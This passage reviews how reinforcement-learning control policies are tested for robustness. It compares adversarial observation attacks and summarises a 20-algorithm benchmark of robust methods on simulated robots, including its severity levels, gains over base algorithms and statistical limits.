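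The results also depend heavily on the choice of attack. The MAD attack looks for a small change to the observation that alters the policy's action as much as possible. The standard Walker2d policy kept 97 percent of its return under this attack, so it would have seemed robust if tested only with MAD. It kept only 7 percent under PA-AD, which trains an adversary to lower the return. The strongest attack varied by task. SA-RL, which also trains an adversary, did the most damage to the standard policies on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while PA-AD did the most on Walker2d and Ant. On Hopper, the standard policy's return was 823 under PA-AD and 79 under SA-RL.

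An attack that works well against one agent can be weak against another, so a short, fixed list of attacks can overstate robustness. A poorly trained adversary can also make a policy look more robust than it is. A fair test therefore requires tuning the adversary separately for each agent. Even then, a high return may only mean that the adversary failed to find a weakness, though a low return does prove that one exists.

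### One benchmark for twenty algorithms

Papers on robust methods usually use their own perturbations and baselines, so their results are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues tested 20 algorithms, six standard and 14 robust, under shared conditions. The full grid has 220 perturbation configurations, half for the eight algorithms that learn by interacting with a simulator and half for the 12 that learn from fixed data. The tasks include running robots, robot arms, mazes and driving. They trained each algorithm with five seeds and ran each frozen policy for 20 episodes per configuration.

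The configurations fall into four levels of severity. For the running robots, gravity, body shape and actuator strength each change by 10 percent at the mildest level and by 40 percent at the most severe. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets roughly 0 and an expert or reference policy gets 100.

Robust methods did better on average at every level, but their lead over standard methods fell from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. Part of this narrowing may simply reflect the decline in both groups' scores, since halving both would also halve the gap. The mildest level also favours the benchmark's DR-SAC, which is SAC with domain randomisation, not the distributionally robust method of the same name by Cui and colleagues. On the running tasks, the benchmark's DR-SAC trains with gravity, body shape and actuator strength varying by up to 10 percent, so the mildest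 perturbations fall within its training range.

The lead also mixes the benefit of the robust technique with the quality of the algorithm underneath. Chen and colleagues separate the two by comparing methods with their own base algorithms where possible:

| Type of robust method | Gain over own base algorithm (95% interval) | Lead over average standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
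| Online, changes the training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, uses a generative model | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

The last group has the largest lead, but all three of its methods build on IQL, a strong offline algorithm. Their gain over IQL itself is 2.5 points, and the interval includes zero. The third and fourth rows each rely on a single method with a matching base algorithm. In the first row, two of the three methods, ATLA and ATLA-SA, train against an adversary that falsifies observations. They trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for PPO, their base algorithm, so some of their gain may come from the longer training.

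A separate set of 44 configurations, all on the Hopper, varied one source of error at a time. The kind of error a method targets did not reliably predict where it did best. SAC with domain randomisation, which targets changed dynamics, led on dynamics but also on delayed actions. ATLA-SA, which targets false observations, led on observations but also on disturbed actions. The observation tests used random noise and the MAD attack, so they don't show how ATLA-SA would rank under attack by learned adversaries such as PA-AD.

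Chen and colleagues also combined several errors, but only for ATLA-SA and RORL, the strongest online and offline robust methods. On Hopper, they changed friction, mass and actuator strength, pushed the torso with 119 newtons at intervals, added noise to the torques and delayed actions by one or two steps. On Pusher, where a robot arm pushes an object, the changes were far more extreme, with joint damping between 0.02 and 1,800 times its normal value. Both methods fell below half their normal scores, and the combined errors lowered scores more than any single error did.

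This is weaker evidence than it may seem that errors amplify each other. On the Hopper, delay alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, and changed dynamics reduced it even more, so a combined score below half was to be expected. The result does show that two of the best available methods can't handle a realistic mixture of problems on this robot. The other 18 algorithms might do better or worse.

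The benchmark averages scores over configurations, so a policy that fails completely in one of them can still rank highly. Twenty episodes are also too few to rule out rare failures. If a policy succeeds in all 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Neural controllers can be certified for untested conditions too, but only on much smaller systems. For robots like those in the benchmark, shared tests are the best evidence for choosing between methods, but they don't guarantee that the chosen method will be safe.

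The result of a robustness test depends on what it measures as well as what it perturbs. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer under changed friction, mass, damping and delay. PPO with domain randomisation and SPiDR-PPO, a method that also limits strain on the joints, both succeeded 99.6 percent of the time. But PPO with domain randomisation exceeded the limit on joint strain in every episode, while SPiDR-PPO stayed within it in 84 percent of them. A policy that controls two robot arms from camera images kept 95 percent of its performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33 percent under the strongest image blur.
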